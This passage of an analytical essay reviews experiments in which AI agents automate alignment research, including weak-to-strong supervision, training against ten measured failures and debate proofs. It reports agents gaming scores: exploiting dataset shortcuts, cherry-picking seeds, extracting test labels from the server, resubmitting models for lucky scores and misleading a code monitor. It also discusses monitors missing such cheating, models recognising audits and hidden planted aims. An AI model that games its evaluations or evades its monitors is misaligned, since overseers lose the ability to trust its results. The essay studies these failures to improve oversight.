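1. Ask the untrained student which answer is better, for instance with three different wordings and with the two answers in both orders. The six replies give a first opinion, and how much they vary shows how stable it is.
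2. Estimate how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example, depending on how confident it is, how strongly the student leans and whether the two agree. Without correct labels to compare against, the method chooses the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave.
3. Combine the student's opinion with the teacher's label to get a new label in the form of a probability.
4. Train the student on the new labels, use its improved opinions to re-estimate the teacher's error rates, and compute the labels again. Do this twice.

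For the third step, suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 70%, the teacher picks B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on such pairs. Answer A gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and B gets 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the new label favors A, with a probability of 61%, even though the teacher picked B. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, the label would give B a probability of 79%.

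Another method, which scored 0.93, runs its own search. It makes random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that make the student's answers more confident and less dependent on which answer comes first. A much simpler method, which scored 0.68, trains the student on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them in smaller steps. This is close to one of the methods the two authors had tuned, so their 0.23 was far below what a fairly simple method could reach.

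Wen and colleagues call some of the ideas "alien" and give Overlap Density as their example. This method trains the student only on examples where the teacher's label fits well with how the student already groups the data. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) had already used the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* for the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher can use, and a hard one, which only the student can learn. They had also published an algorithm for finding such examples. The agents' selection rule is different, but its name and purpose had appeared in that paper over a year earlier.

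### Different starting directions

Each agent on the first team began with a short, vague research direction from the researchers. One direction, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 454*, was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with methods that draw out a model's knowledge without labels. A second team of nine agents, given no directions, soon settled on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions, and made slower progress. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the second team still reached almost three times the human baseline.

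FunSearch kept separate populations of programs to avoid the same problem. But the comparison here involved only one team of each kind, so part of the difference may be luck. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a later experiment on other alignment problems that found no benefit from human directions.

In the smaller trials that Wen and colleagues ran while developing the system, more detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. A fixed sequence of steps led agents to start full training runs before checking whether an idea's main assumption held. Agents with no set workflow first tested the assumption with little compute. Giving agents a list of specific ideas prepared in advance also failed, partly because many sensible-sounding ideas didn't work.

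The same trials suggested that agents have an advantage over evolutionary search that uses only scores. When a good method scores badly because a poor setting made training unstable, an evolutionary search might drop the method, whereas an agent can read the training log, fix the setting and try again.

### New datasets and a production model

A method that scores well on one dataset may depend on peculiarities of that dataset. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' ideas on two new tasks: judging whether solutions to maths problems were correct, and judging whether programs were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods.

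The top-scoring idea worked on both mathematics and code, with PGRs of 0.94 and 0.47. The code score was still about twice the best human-tuned result. The other idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the student model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

These tests changed the task but kept the same small models. Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correcting method described above on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between chat answers. Accuracy on held-out data rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Sonnet 4's initial judgments about which answer was better were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they prompted for these judgments poorly, because they tried only a one-word choice between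 A and B and did not let the model reason first.

One trial of one method is too little to support the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, which says the results "vanished in production". Anthropic's summary describes the method tried in production as the agents' most effective, but the technical report gives it a PGR of 0.78, well below the record of 0.97. The top-scoring method may therefore never have been tried in production. Still, the only test on a large model found no clear benefit, so the evidence for the agents' methods is limited to small models.

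### Unlimited access to the test scores

The agents could request unlimited scores from the server. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Some of the winner's lead may therefore be luck, as in the searches for ways to chain model calls.

As a rough estimate, if the test had 2,000 examples and the gap between teacher and ceiling were 20 points, chance would typically move a student's PGR by about 0.05. The best of 100 equally good students would then score about 0.12 too high, if their errors were unrelated. Luck of this size could change which of the leading methods ranked first, but it could not explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. Luck on the chat test also would not easily explain the result on mathematics.

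Repeated scoring can also help a method in ways that the real problem would not allow. Burns and colleagues found that using the correct test labels only to decide when to stop training raised PGR by about 0.05 on chatbot preferences and 0.15 on other language tasks. They called this cheating and did not count it as a valid method. They also kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of their experiments until the end. The agents could also use their scores to choose the method, its settings and the random starting point.

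If people have to supervise a model on questions they can't answer, they won't have the correct labels needed to compute PGR, so they can't use it to guide the search. They will have to develop a method on questions with known answers and trust that it also works on the questions they can't answer. The tests on new tasks and on Sonnet 4 are therefore better evidence of how useful the method would be in practice than the score of 0.97.

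### Reward hacking

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR without making any progress on weak-to-strong supervision. The hacks were of four kinds:

- **Dataset shortcuts.** Agents found patterns that happened to go with the right label. On the mathematics task, for instance, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct.
- **Lucky seeds.** Agents trained many students that differed only in their random starting point, kept the best and built on it.
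- **Information from the scoring server.** Agents worked out some of the correct test labels from the scores that the server returned.
- **Running the code to be judged.** Instead of having the student judge whether a program was right, agents tested the program.

The human researchers had not predicted any of these hacks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected the hacks and disqualified the entries that used them.

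Some of the hacks would have been hard to spot from the predictions alone. An agent that runs a program and reports whether it works gives a correct label, so its high accuracy is real. But the label doesn't come from the weak teacher or the student's own knowledge, and the experiment was meant to measure how much those two could achieve. PGR was a proxy that measured accuracy but not how the agent achieved it. Testing on harder or different examples doesn't necessarily expose the hacks. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited shortcuts also did well on the separate test sets, because the same shortcuts worked there.

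The researchers found that capping how often agents could request a score suppressed the hacks only when the cap was extreme, such as about ten requests over hundreds of hours. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their requests and used the same hacks.

Other teams have seen similar behaviour. Arcadia Impact's *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes groups of four to six Claude agents that each worked for about 16 hours. In one run with healthy-looking scores, an agent decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-copies of the same solution, hoping for a lucky result. Another ignored the public test and optimised directly against the held-out one. A commenter on the post had told Claude, in a separate project, that its true goal was to do well on a hidden test set. Claude still used its last 13 submissions to try different random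 seeds and improve its score on another hidden set, which it could check by submitting solutions.

### How fair was the comparison with people?

The nine agents worked for 800 hours in total, while the two human researchers worked for about 112, assuming eight-hour days for seven days. The comparison is therefore unequal in time, but agent-hours are much cheaper, so comparing costs is more favorable to the agents. At $150 an hour, the researchers' time would have cost about $16,800 before any computing costs, close to the agents' total of $18,000.

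The starting points also differed. The two authors tuned four existing methods, while the agents began with the humans' code and could invent new methods. The agents could also score their attempts on the test set as often as they liked over 800 hours. A fairer comparison would let experienced researchers invent methods for as long as their budget lasted, with the same access to scores, and then test each side's best method on data that neither had used. Another useful comparison would be a simple program that tunes the four old methods with the same number of scored attempts, since crude baselines have matched elaborate systems on several of the earlier problems.

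The experiment therefore doesn't establish that Claude is a better alignment researcher than the people who ran it. But it is good evidence that a team with a suitable score can now buy several weeks of competent experimenting for the price of a few weeks of one researcher's time. The simple method that scored 0.68 supports this, because a person could have found it, but the two researchers didn't in their week of work.

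### Designing the evaluation

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations whose scores agents can improve without overfitting. Their own difficulties support this. They worked hard to remove shortcuts from the three datasets they built. In the code dataset, for example, they made right and wrong programs equally common at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty alone could not predict correctness. The agents still found so many ways around the mathematics and code tasks that the team used only the chat dataset for the main search.

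They suggest giving agents several datasets from different fields during the search, then testing the results on entirely new ones. Agents would then gain less from a trick that works on only one dataset. Arcadia Impact got its best result on a task where its agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The agents reached the top score almost immediately, so the score stopped being useful. They then devised harder tests of their own and used these to improve their methods. The agents did much the same when Arcadia Impact repeated the run, but a team can't count on agents to do this.

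Wen and colleagues also had to understand and check the agents' methods, which took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. They expect both tasks to become harder if developers train agents only to get high scores, and they suggest also training agents to produce work that people can follow.

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a general solution could help with problems that have no clear score. People could use it to train agents to judge work on these problems, even though human judgements of that work are unreliable. The method would have to carry over to tasks where nobody has correct labels to test it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that an automated researcher's mistakes can go unnoticed on such tasks.

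## Automated researchers on ten measured alignment failures

Anthropic's next experiment, released in August 2026, avoided tasks where mistakes can go unnoticed in this way. Chen and colleagues chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure and had AI agents look for training methods that reduce them. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). A later version dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

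### How the search worked

For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve. The search then went like this:

1. Four "librarian" agents survey the published methods and write a short recipe for each.
2. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the others' results, picks a training method and describes it in a short paper.
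3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or text written by a stronger model. A second monitor rejects code that doesn't match its paper.
4. The method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program tests the trained model and posts the score on a leaderboard. The agents then try again, for up to 48 hours.

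Short training runs let the agents test about 150 methods per failure. Writing the paper first stops an agent from inventing an explanation to fit its result. The ban on text from stronger models means an agent can't just have the small model imitate Claude.

The agents also submitted a trained model, whereas in April they had submitted predictions. The scoring program now ran the student model on the questions directly, so an agent could no longer answer them by other means.

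### The score and the safeguards

As with PGR, each benchmark score is the share of a gap that training closes, but here the gap runs from the untrained model's result to a perfect one. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores (for three benchmarks, the cube root of the scores' product).

Suppose one method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks, and another closes 50% of each. The first method's geometric mean is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 43%, so the second scores higher, even though its ordinary average is lower (50% against 63%). A method scores zero if it leaves even one benchmark no better than before, so an agent has little reason to exploit the quirks of a single benchmark. The winning method for sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was 26%, which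 implies that it closed only about 8% on the third.

Three other safeguards covered what this score could miss:

- **A capability check.** A model can look safer by becoming less useful, so the scoring program also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. It disqualified methods that caused a clear drop in any of them.
- **A hidden benchmark.** This tested the same failure in a setting the agents had never seen. For power seeking and privacy, it was only a separate part of a benchmark that the agents were already optimising, which makes it a weaker test.
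- **Audits.** Benchmark questions are fixed, so Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test. A judge model rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10.

The hidden benchmark helped decide which of the leading methods to audit, so for these small models, the audit was the only test not used to choose the method.

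### Results

On all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The audited methods also made the models safer in almost every comparison, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The methods still worked when Chen and colleagues used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, although the largest of those had only 14 billion parameters.

The table gives scores on the benchmarks the agents optimised. The last column does not account for the capability check, which some human ideas failed. A dash means there was no human idea.

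| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the agents | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | – |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | – |
| Power seeking | takes harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need | 41% | 23% |
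| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% | – |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks | helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 10% |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing | 79% | 15% |
| Deception | says things it knows are false when under pressure | 82% | 68% |
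| Reward hacking | exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% | 0% |

Optimising several benchmarks at once was essential. When a team working on prompt injection had only one benchmark to improve, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different single benchmark, also made large gains, but almost none of those gains carried over to other benchmarks.

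Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard for two failures. On deception, the untrained model's audit score was 7.5, which a middling method lowered to 5.4 and the winner to only 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the search after the middle of the leaderboard therefore added little safety. The benchmarks may have stopped being informative at that point, or such small models may not be able to get much safer in 30 minutes of training. Four audited methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right.

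### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose training methods for seven of the failures. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, which the team implemented and tested. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks. On reward hacking and social bias, every human idea scored zero, so the agents needed only a score above zero to beat them.

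The human researchers never saw a result, so they couldn't fix a bad setting or drop an idea that failed, while the agents could do both about 150 times. The experiment therefore compares a search with untested first attempts. This isn't a direct comparison, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as one.

The agents' figure is also the best of many noisy scores. As a rough estimate, if 150 equally good methods each closed half the gap on three 200-question benchmarks, and their errors were unrelated, the best would appear about nine points better than it was. That is much smaller than the agents' lead on jailbreaks, but luck could account for much of their 14-point lead on deception or sycophancy.

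Anthropic's announcement makes the difference on deception look larger than this. It compares the agents' 85%, an average of the best results from several runs, with the 20% closed by the average human idea rather than the 68% closed by the best one.

That idea and the agents' winning method for deception were also very similar. Both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question, using its own answers as the target. The agents' version works like this:

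1. Ask the model ordinary questions, such as the capital of Australia, and record its answers.
2. Add pressure to the same questions, for instance by offering a $200 tip for a pleasing answer, and train the model to answer as before.
3. Put a false statement into a passage and train the model to correct it. Put a true statement into an otherwise identical passage and train the model to continue. The model then can't succeed by contradicting everything.
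4. Include harmless requests about format and train the model to follow them, so that it doesn't learn to ignore every added instruction.

The human proposal included similar controls and a plan for choosing among versions of the trained model. Its author might well have improved it after seeing some results.

The agents' cost advantage is clearer. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128, excluding graphics processors, while a single idea from a researcher could cost $1,200.

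Starting the agents from human ideas didn't help. Thirty runs that each began with one of the researchers' proposals did about as well as thirty that chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas made the early search more varied, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. The agents mostly settled on whatever approach dominated the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents' literature survey may already have given them much of what a human proposal would add.

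### What the safer models lost

Instruction-following scores fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the capability check because it used only 200 prompts, too few to reject drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Any single drop could be noise, but ten out of ten is unlikely to be. If training had no effect, all ten scores would fall in about one in a thousand experiments, or somewhat more often because several runs started from the same model. The reward-hacking method also lowered its model's school mathematics score by ten points.

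Anthropic's announcement nevertheless says the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities". The current version of the paper says the methods "largely" preserve capabilities, which is closer to the evidence. Anthropic has released the code and benchmarks, but as of early December 2026 no outside team appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique.

Two longer runs showed a similar trade-off in larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents spent a week on each model, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. In these runs, the audit provided the score, and an extra check rejected models that had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. On the 32-billion model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6, roughly equivalent to closing a fifth of the gap on each behaviour. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but the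 refusal check rejected it because the model refused too often. Without that check, the search would have selected a model that scored much better on safety but was less helpful. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed the refusal check.

### Cheating

After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious. They flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as attempts to cheat. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the monitor that approved the code. Some attempts fell into more than one of these categories. Only one flagged method, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became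 a reported result.

Agents can be much more persistent about this when the score is noisier. In one run in Arcadia Impact's *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, agents had to improve a blog post that language models judged. They kept resubmitting the same text, and went back to it after the researchers told them to try something new. After about 150 submissions, the post was almost unchanged.

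The figure of 39 is a minimum, because it counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of it, since Opus 4.8 still tends to mention plans to cheat when it reasons, though a future model might not.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Developers may eventually want today's models to align more capable successors. Chen and colleagues tried an early version of this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker, scoring 156 on a general capability index, compared with 158 for that version of Opus 4.8.

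Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten failures together, without making any significantly worse. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This result on a large model is much better than the one in April, when the agents' method gave Claude Sonnet 4 a gain within the noise. But here Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts, and Chen and colleagues report no separate test of that attempt. They also didn't check whether extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks would undo the improvement.

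Anthropic describes the winning data as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. The comparison favours the winning data, because the production procedure also has to deal with behaviour that this audit didn't measure, and because the unfinished model had already had some alignment training.

The experiment also didn't solve the problem of supervising a model on questions its supervisor can't answer. Sonnet 5 could try out its data and get a score, and an AI judge can often recognise deception or a harmful answer in a conversation without being as capable as the model that produced it.

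### What an audit score can show

Because the auditor invents new scenarios, a better audit score is good evidence that training did more than teach a model the answers to a benchmark, but it is much weaker evidence about rare failures. The week-long runs audited each model over 548 conversations. If a model seriously misbehaved in one of every thousand conversations, 58% of audits that size would contain no example, yet the model would misbehave about a thousand times a day if it had a million conversations a day.

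A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. In the larger experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected models that showed more signs of recognising an audit, but a model that noticed and didn't mention it would have passed. Realistic tests are hard to build. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested three earlier Claude models and found no signs that they would sabotage research. But its test scenarios were still somewhat recognisable to the models, and it warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

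An audit also covers only the failures that someone has thought to look for and that the judge can recognise. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when agents work on a task for days. Each test would then be slow and expensive, so an automated researcher could no longer try hundreds of ideas.

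## What decided the cases, and which alignment problems share it

Several features could decide whether a search succeeds, including the resources needed to test an idea. The table compares the main cases on these features. "Held up" means that a result also worked in settings outside the search.

| Case | Checker | Cost of one check | What people supplied | Held up? | Against direct effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
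| Sums of fifth powers | exact | tiny | the choice to seek a counterexample | yes | settled a question open since the 18th century |
| Massalin's superoptimiser | tests, then inspection | 1/50,000 of a second | a set of instructions | yes | 4 instructions against 6 |
| STOKE | tests, then a proof | over 1/100 of a second per proof | the edits and the partial credit | yes | slightly faster than an expert's code |
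| AlphaDev | nearly exact tests | tiny | a set of instructions | yes | saved one instruction, but a person soon beat it |
| GenProg | weak tests | one run of the tests | existing test suites | no | fixed 2 of 105 defects |
| Bun port | about 60,000 tests | one run of the tests | the old program | mostly | 11 days against an estimated year for three engineers |
| Robbins conjecture | exact | tiny | an easier target | yes | settled it after 60 years |
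| Equational theories | exact | usually small | ideas for the hardest 1% | yes | 22 million answers |
| Riemann hypothesis | exact | large | the statement and expert guidance | yes | settled it after 167 years |
| Small matrix products | exact | under a second | the table to decompose | yes | 48 or 47 multiplications against 49 |
| AlphaEvolve's 67 problems | exact or numerical | seconds to minutes | scoring and hints | usually | matched most records and beat several |
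| FunSearch's bin packing | exact, for one kind of input | small | the inputs | no | lost to a simple tuned rule |
| EURISKO in Traveller | the game's real rules | one simulated battle | regular reviews | yes | won two tournaments |
| EURISKO's heuristics | its own records and Lenat's opinion | varied | the notation | no | few useful results |
| Architecture search | noisy accuracy | a day or two on one processor | building blocks and training recipe | partly | little better than random choice |
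| VeLO | speed on small tasks | training a small network | the tasks | no | no better than standard optimisers |
| Weak-to-strong agents | known answers, used as a proxy | under two hours | models, data and score | on some small tasks | 0.97 against 0.23, with unequal effort |
| Ten alignment failures | benchmarks, used as proxies | half an hour plus testing | the benchmarks | yes, up to 14 billion parameters | beat untested human ideas |

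### What separates success from failure

Nearly every clear success had a checker that wrong answers rarely passed and that measured what people wanted. Wrong patches passed GenProg's tests, and FunSearch's bin-packing evaluator covered only one kind of item.

The long search for a better 3 × 3 matrix scheme shows that an exact checker was not enough by itself. When a search stalls, either no better answer exists or the generator can't reach it. People made most of their progress on such problems by changing the formulation, as Winker did for the Robbins conjecture and FunSearch's users did for cap sets. People supplied a formulation in every row of the table, so what matters is how good it was.

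The speed of a check mattered less, and mainly determines how crude the generator can be. Massalin's test was fast enough to make blind enumeration practical, while a team that has time for only a hundred tests needs a generator whose proposals are often good. In architecture search, the check was slow and noisy, and there was very little to gain because even the worst random network did well.

Some cases fit this account badly. Bun's tests missed 19 faults, yet the port succeeded because the old program defined the right behaviour and the agents' code was mostly correct to begin with. The Lion optimiser came from a search that used small, imperfect tests, but people then simplified the rule and tried it on larger networks. OpenAI's result on the exponent of matrix multiplication doesn't belong in the table because a general model produced it directly, though an exact checker helps direct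 solving too.

The table also can't give success rates, because people rarely publish searches that found nothing. Most of the failures it lists therefore looked like successes at first.

### Finding a failure and showing there is none

Lander and Parkin's program could find a counterexample to Euler's conjecture but could not have shown that there was none. Computer scientists distinguish the two kinds of question by which answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A question is in NP if every "yes" has such a proof, and in coNP if every "no" does. "Does some input make this circuit output 1?" is in NP because the input is the proof. "Does every input make it output 0?" is in coNP because one counterexample proves the answer is no, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every yes.

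AI models raise both kinds of question. If a prompt gets a model to reveal a password, anyone can check by running the prompt. To show that no prompt does so, one would have to rule out about 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens alone, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the ideal as a proof that a model obeys a specification on every input. Nobody has such a proof for a large language model, and someone would first have to write the specification.

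Random testing gives a weaker guarantee. If a model fails in a fraction r of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when r is about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million conversations without a failure, and the result would apply only to conversations like the ones sampled.

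The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group, wants to do better than sampling by using knowledge of a model's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* presents this as a step towards preventing catastrophic misalignment. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ trials to see it once. *Competing with sampling* explains that someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately from about three million samples and multiply the results. Each condition would turn up only about three times, so the estimate would be rough, and it would be badly wrong if the conditions tended to occur together.

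ARC conjectures that a method with enough information about a model's structure can always estimate such quantities at least as accurately as random sampling. So far, ARC has made progress on small networks, many of them with random weights. It has also turned part of the problem into a public contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, with a score that automated search can try to improve.

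No one knows whether such methods can work in general. *A computational no coincidence principle* describes another ARC conjecture, that circuits with surprising properties always have short explanations that a computer can check. The conjecture allows errors on 1% of random circuits. If it allowed none, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

### Theorems about oversight

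Proving theorems about how to supervise AI is the alignment problem most like the Lean proofs of 2026. In debate, a leading proposal for supervision, two AI models argue about an answer and a person judges. Theorists try to prove that the honest side wins under stated assumptions, and a computer can check such a proof. The *Zulip Chat Archive* shows Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors, discussing a simple debate theorem in Lean as early as November 2023.

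*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent debate protocol. One debater, Alice, splits a claim into smaller claims and states which are true. She loses if the other debater, Bob, shows that her argument would fail if only a few of these were wrong. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims, and Alice has to split that one too. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the single claim that remains.

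For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17. If Bob checks one of her 66 at random, he catches her about a quarter of the time. If she had said 50, a single error would overturn her argument and Bob would have to check all 50 papers, so the protocol rejects arguments that fragile.

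With three rounds of such splits, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate, so repeating the debate about 300 times gives a 99% chance of catching it. Checking every one of the smallest claims would take 99³ judgements, or nearly a million. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions.

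Debate usually assumes that one of the two models argues for the right answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption for computations whose result wouldn't change if a small share of the intermediate answers were wrong. The supervisor restores the model to a saved state before each question, so the model can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. In a test with up to 67 million intermediate answers from an image classifier, the supervisor had to check about 80. But the computation was only a majority vote, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the supervisor could have estimated the result from a similar number of samples without the protocol.

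They used AI to write code, draft text and search the literature, but developed the theory themselves. Since AI models proved far harder theorems that autumn, automating such proofs looks feasible. Checking whether the assumptions fit real people and real training is harder. Both papers treat the answers to individual questions as correct by definition, so neither theorem covers a judge with systematic biases. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists other gaps, including how to make training explore enough of the possible arguments and how an honest debater can refute a false argument whose flaw is very hard to locate.

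### Measured failures and searches for new ones

Chen and colleagues' experiment on ten alignment failures is the best evidence on training against failures that people can already measure. Among the older cases, it most resembles architecture search, which also scored trained models on noisy benchmarks. Architecture search researchers were slow to test which parts of their systems helped, but Chen and colleagues ran such tests on sycophancy. When agents couldn't read each other's results, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the literature survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%, and removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition was run only once, so these differences may partly be luck.

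They also tried accepting only methods that an AI judge considered novel. According to the audits, the resulting model was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. In either case, the agents needed a benchmark or an audit to improve against, so they cannot work on a failure that is new or too rare to have a benchmark.

AI can also search for such failures. This is the closest match to Lander and Parkin's problem, because running the model on an input shows what it does. A person or another model may still have to judge whether the behaviour is bad. In December 2025 Anthropic released Bloom, which generates tests for a behaviour the user describes. In March 2026 the company introduced a method that searches for whole categories of user requests that make a model act out of character.

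Finding a behaviour is harder when the model has learned to conceal it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one and made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, a guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which had another AI model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

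Most of the gain came from models trained on documents describing their behaviour. It largely disappeared on models that were trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Tools that examine a model's internal workings also helped on the easier models, but often made the agent do worse on the harder ones. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence but the agent failed to draw the right conclusion, so a stronger agent would probably do better.

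Cheating by research agents is also hard to find. In October, *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced HackBench, a set of 169 records of agents doing machine-learning research, each containing cheating. A typical record has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the cheating. All eight leading models tested as monitors missed some of it. The researchers inserted the cheating themselves in most of the records, so they had reliable answers to score the monitors against.

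### Deciding whether a model hides its aims

Sheshadri and colleagues could check the agent's guesses because they had planted the behaviours themselves. If a model had developed a hidden aim on its own, nobody would know the correct answer in advance. Clear evidence of such an aim would settle the question, but an audit that found nothing would not rule one out, just as the failed search for a shorter 31-input sorting network did not show that none exists.

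The evidence on whether planted aims can be detected is mixed. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to overtly sabotage the company. But a model with a real hidden aim would have reason to act quietly, and a March 2025 study found that models could undermine machine-learning experiments without simple AI monitors noticing.

In principle, a complete explanation of a model's internal workings could show that it has no hidden aim. The difficulty, according to a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, is that a scheming model, one that behaves well for strategic reasons while pursuing another goal, may perform its tasks just as well as an honest one. A method that explains only what matters for performance could therefore miss the scheming, and it can't also explain everything that is irrelevant to performance. An ARC researcher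 replied in 2026 that the group had much clearer answers to such questions than a year before.

### Explaining a model and drawing out what it knows

Current work on explanations is less ambitious. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain what individual parts of a language model do in six tasks that experts had already analysed. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, formed hypotheses and ran its own experiments. Its explanations agreed fairly well with the experts', but so did those of a model that only read a fixed set of results once.

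Agreement with experts was a poor check. Experts had labelled one part of a model as attending to the previous word, but on 150 ordinary passages the previous word got the most attention only 42% of the time. Claude could also recite one of the published analyses from memory, though it used the experimental results too, since its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers scrambled most of them.

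Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no expert. If two parts of a model do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groupings of parts scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groupings averaged about zero. The check tests which parts belong together, but not whether the description of their job is right.

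AM is the closest older case because the value of its output also depended on how Lenat interpreted it. Tying each explanation to a prediction would make the work more like ordinary science. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that does this and records every test. An explanation that predicts the tested cases correctly can still fail on others.

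Eliciting what a model knows has a more severe version of the same problem, because researchers can score a method only on questions they can answer, as in the weak-to-strong experiment. Like FunSearch's bin-packing rules, the method may then fail on other cases. In March 2026 Anthropic published tests of elicitation methods on datasets designed to imitate some of the difficulties of real use. In April it described a way to train models to report behaviour they had learned, and this also worked on models trained in very different ways. Both still relied on cases where the researchers knew the answer.

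### Defining alignment and designing the measures

Deciding what alignment should mean is a problem of formulation. The closest case is EURISKO, because the value of its heuristics depended partly on Lenat's opinion. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* notes that people evaluate conceptual work largely by thinking about it, which is a weaker test than an experiment.

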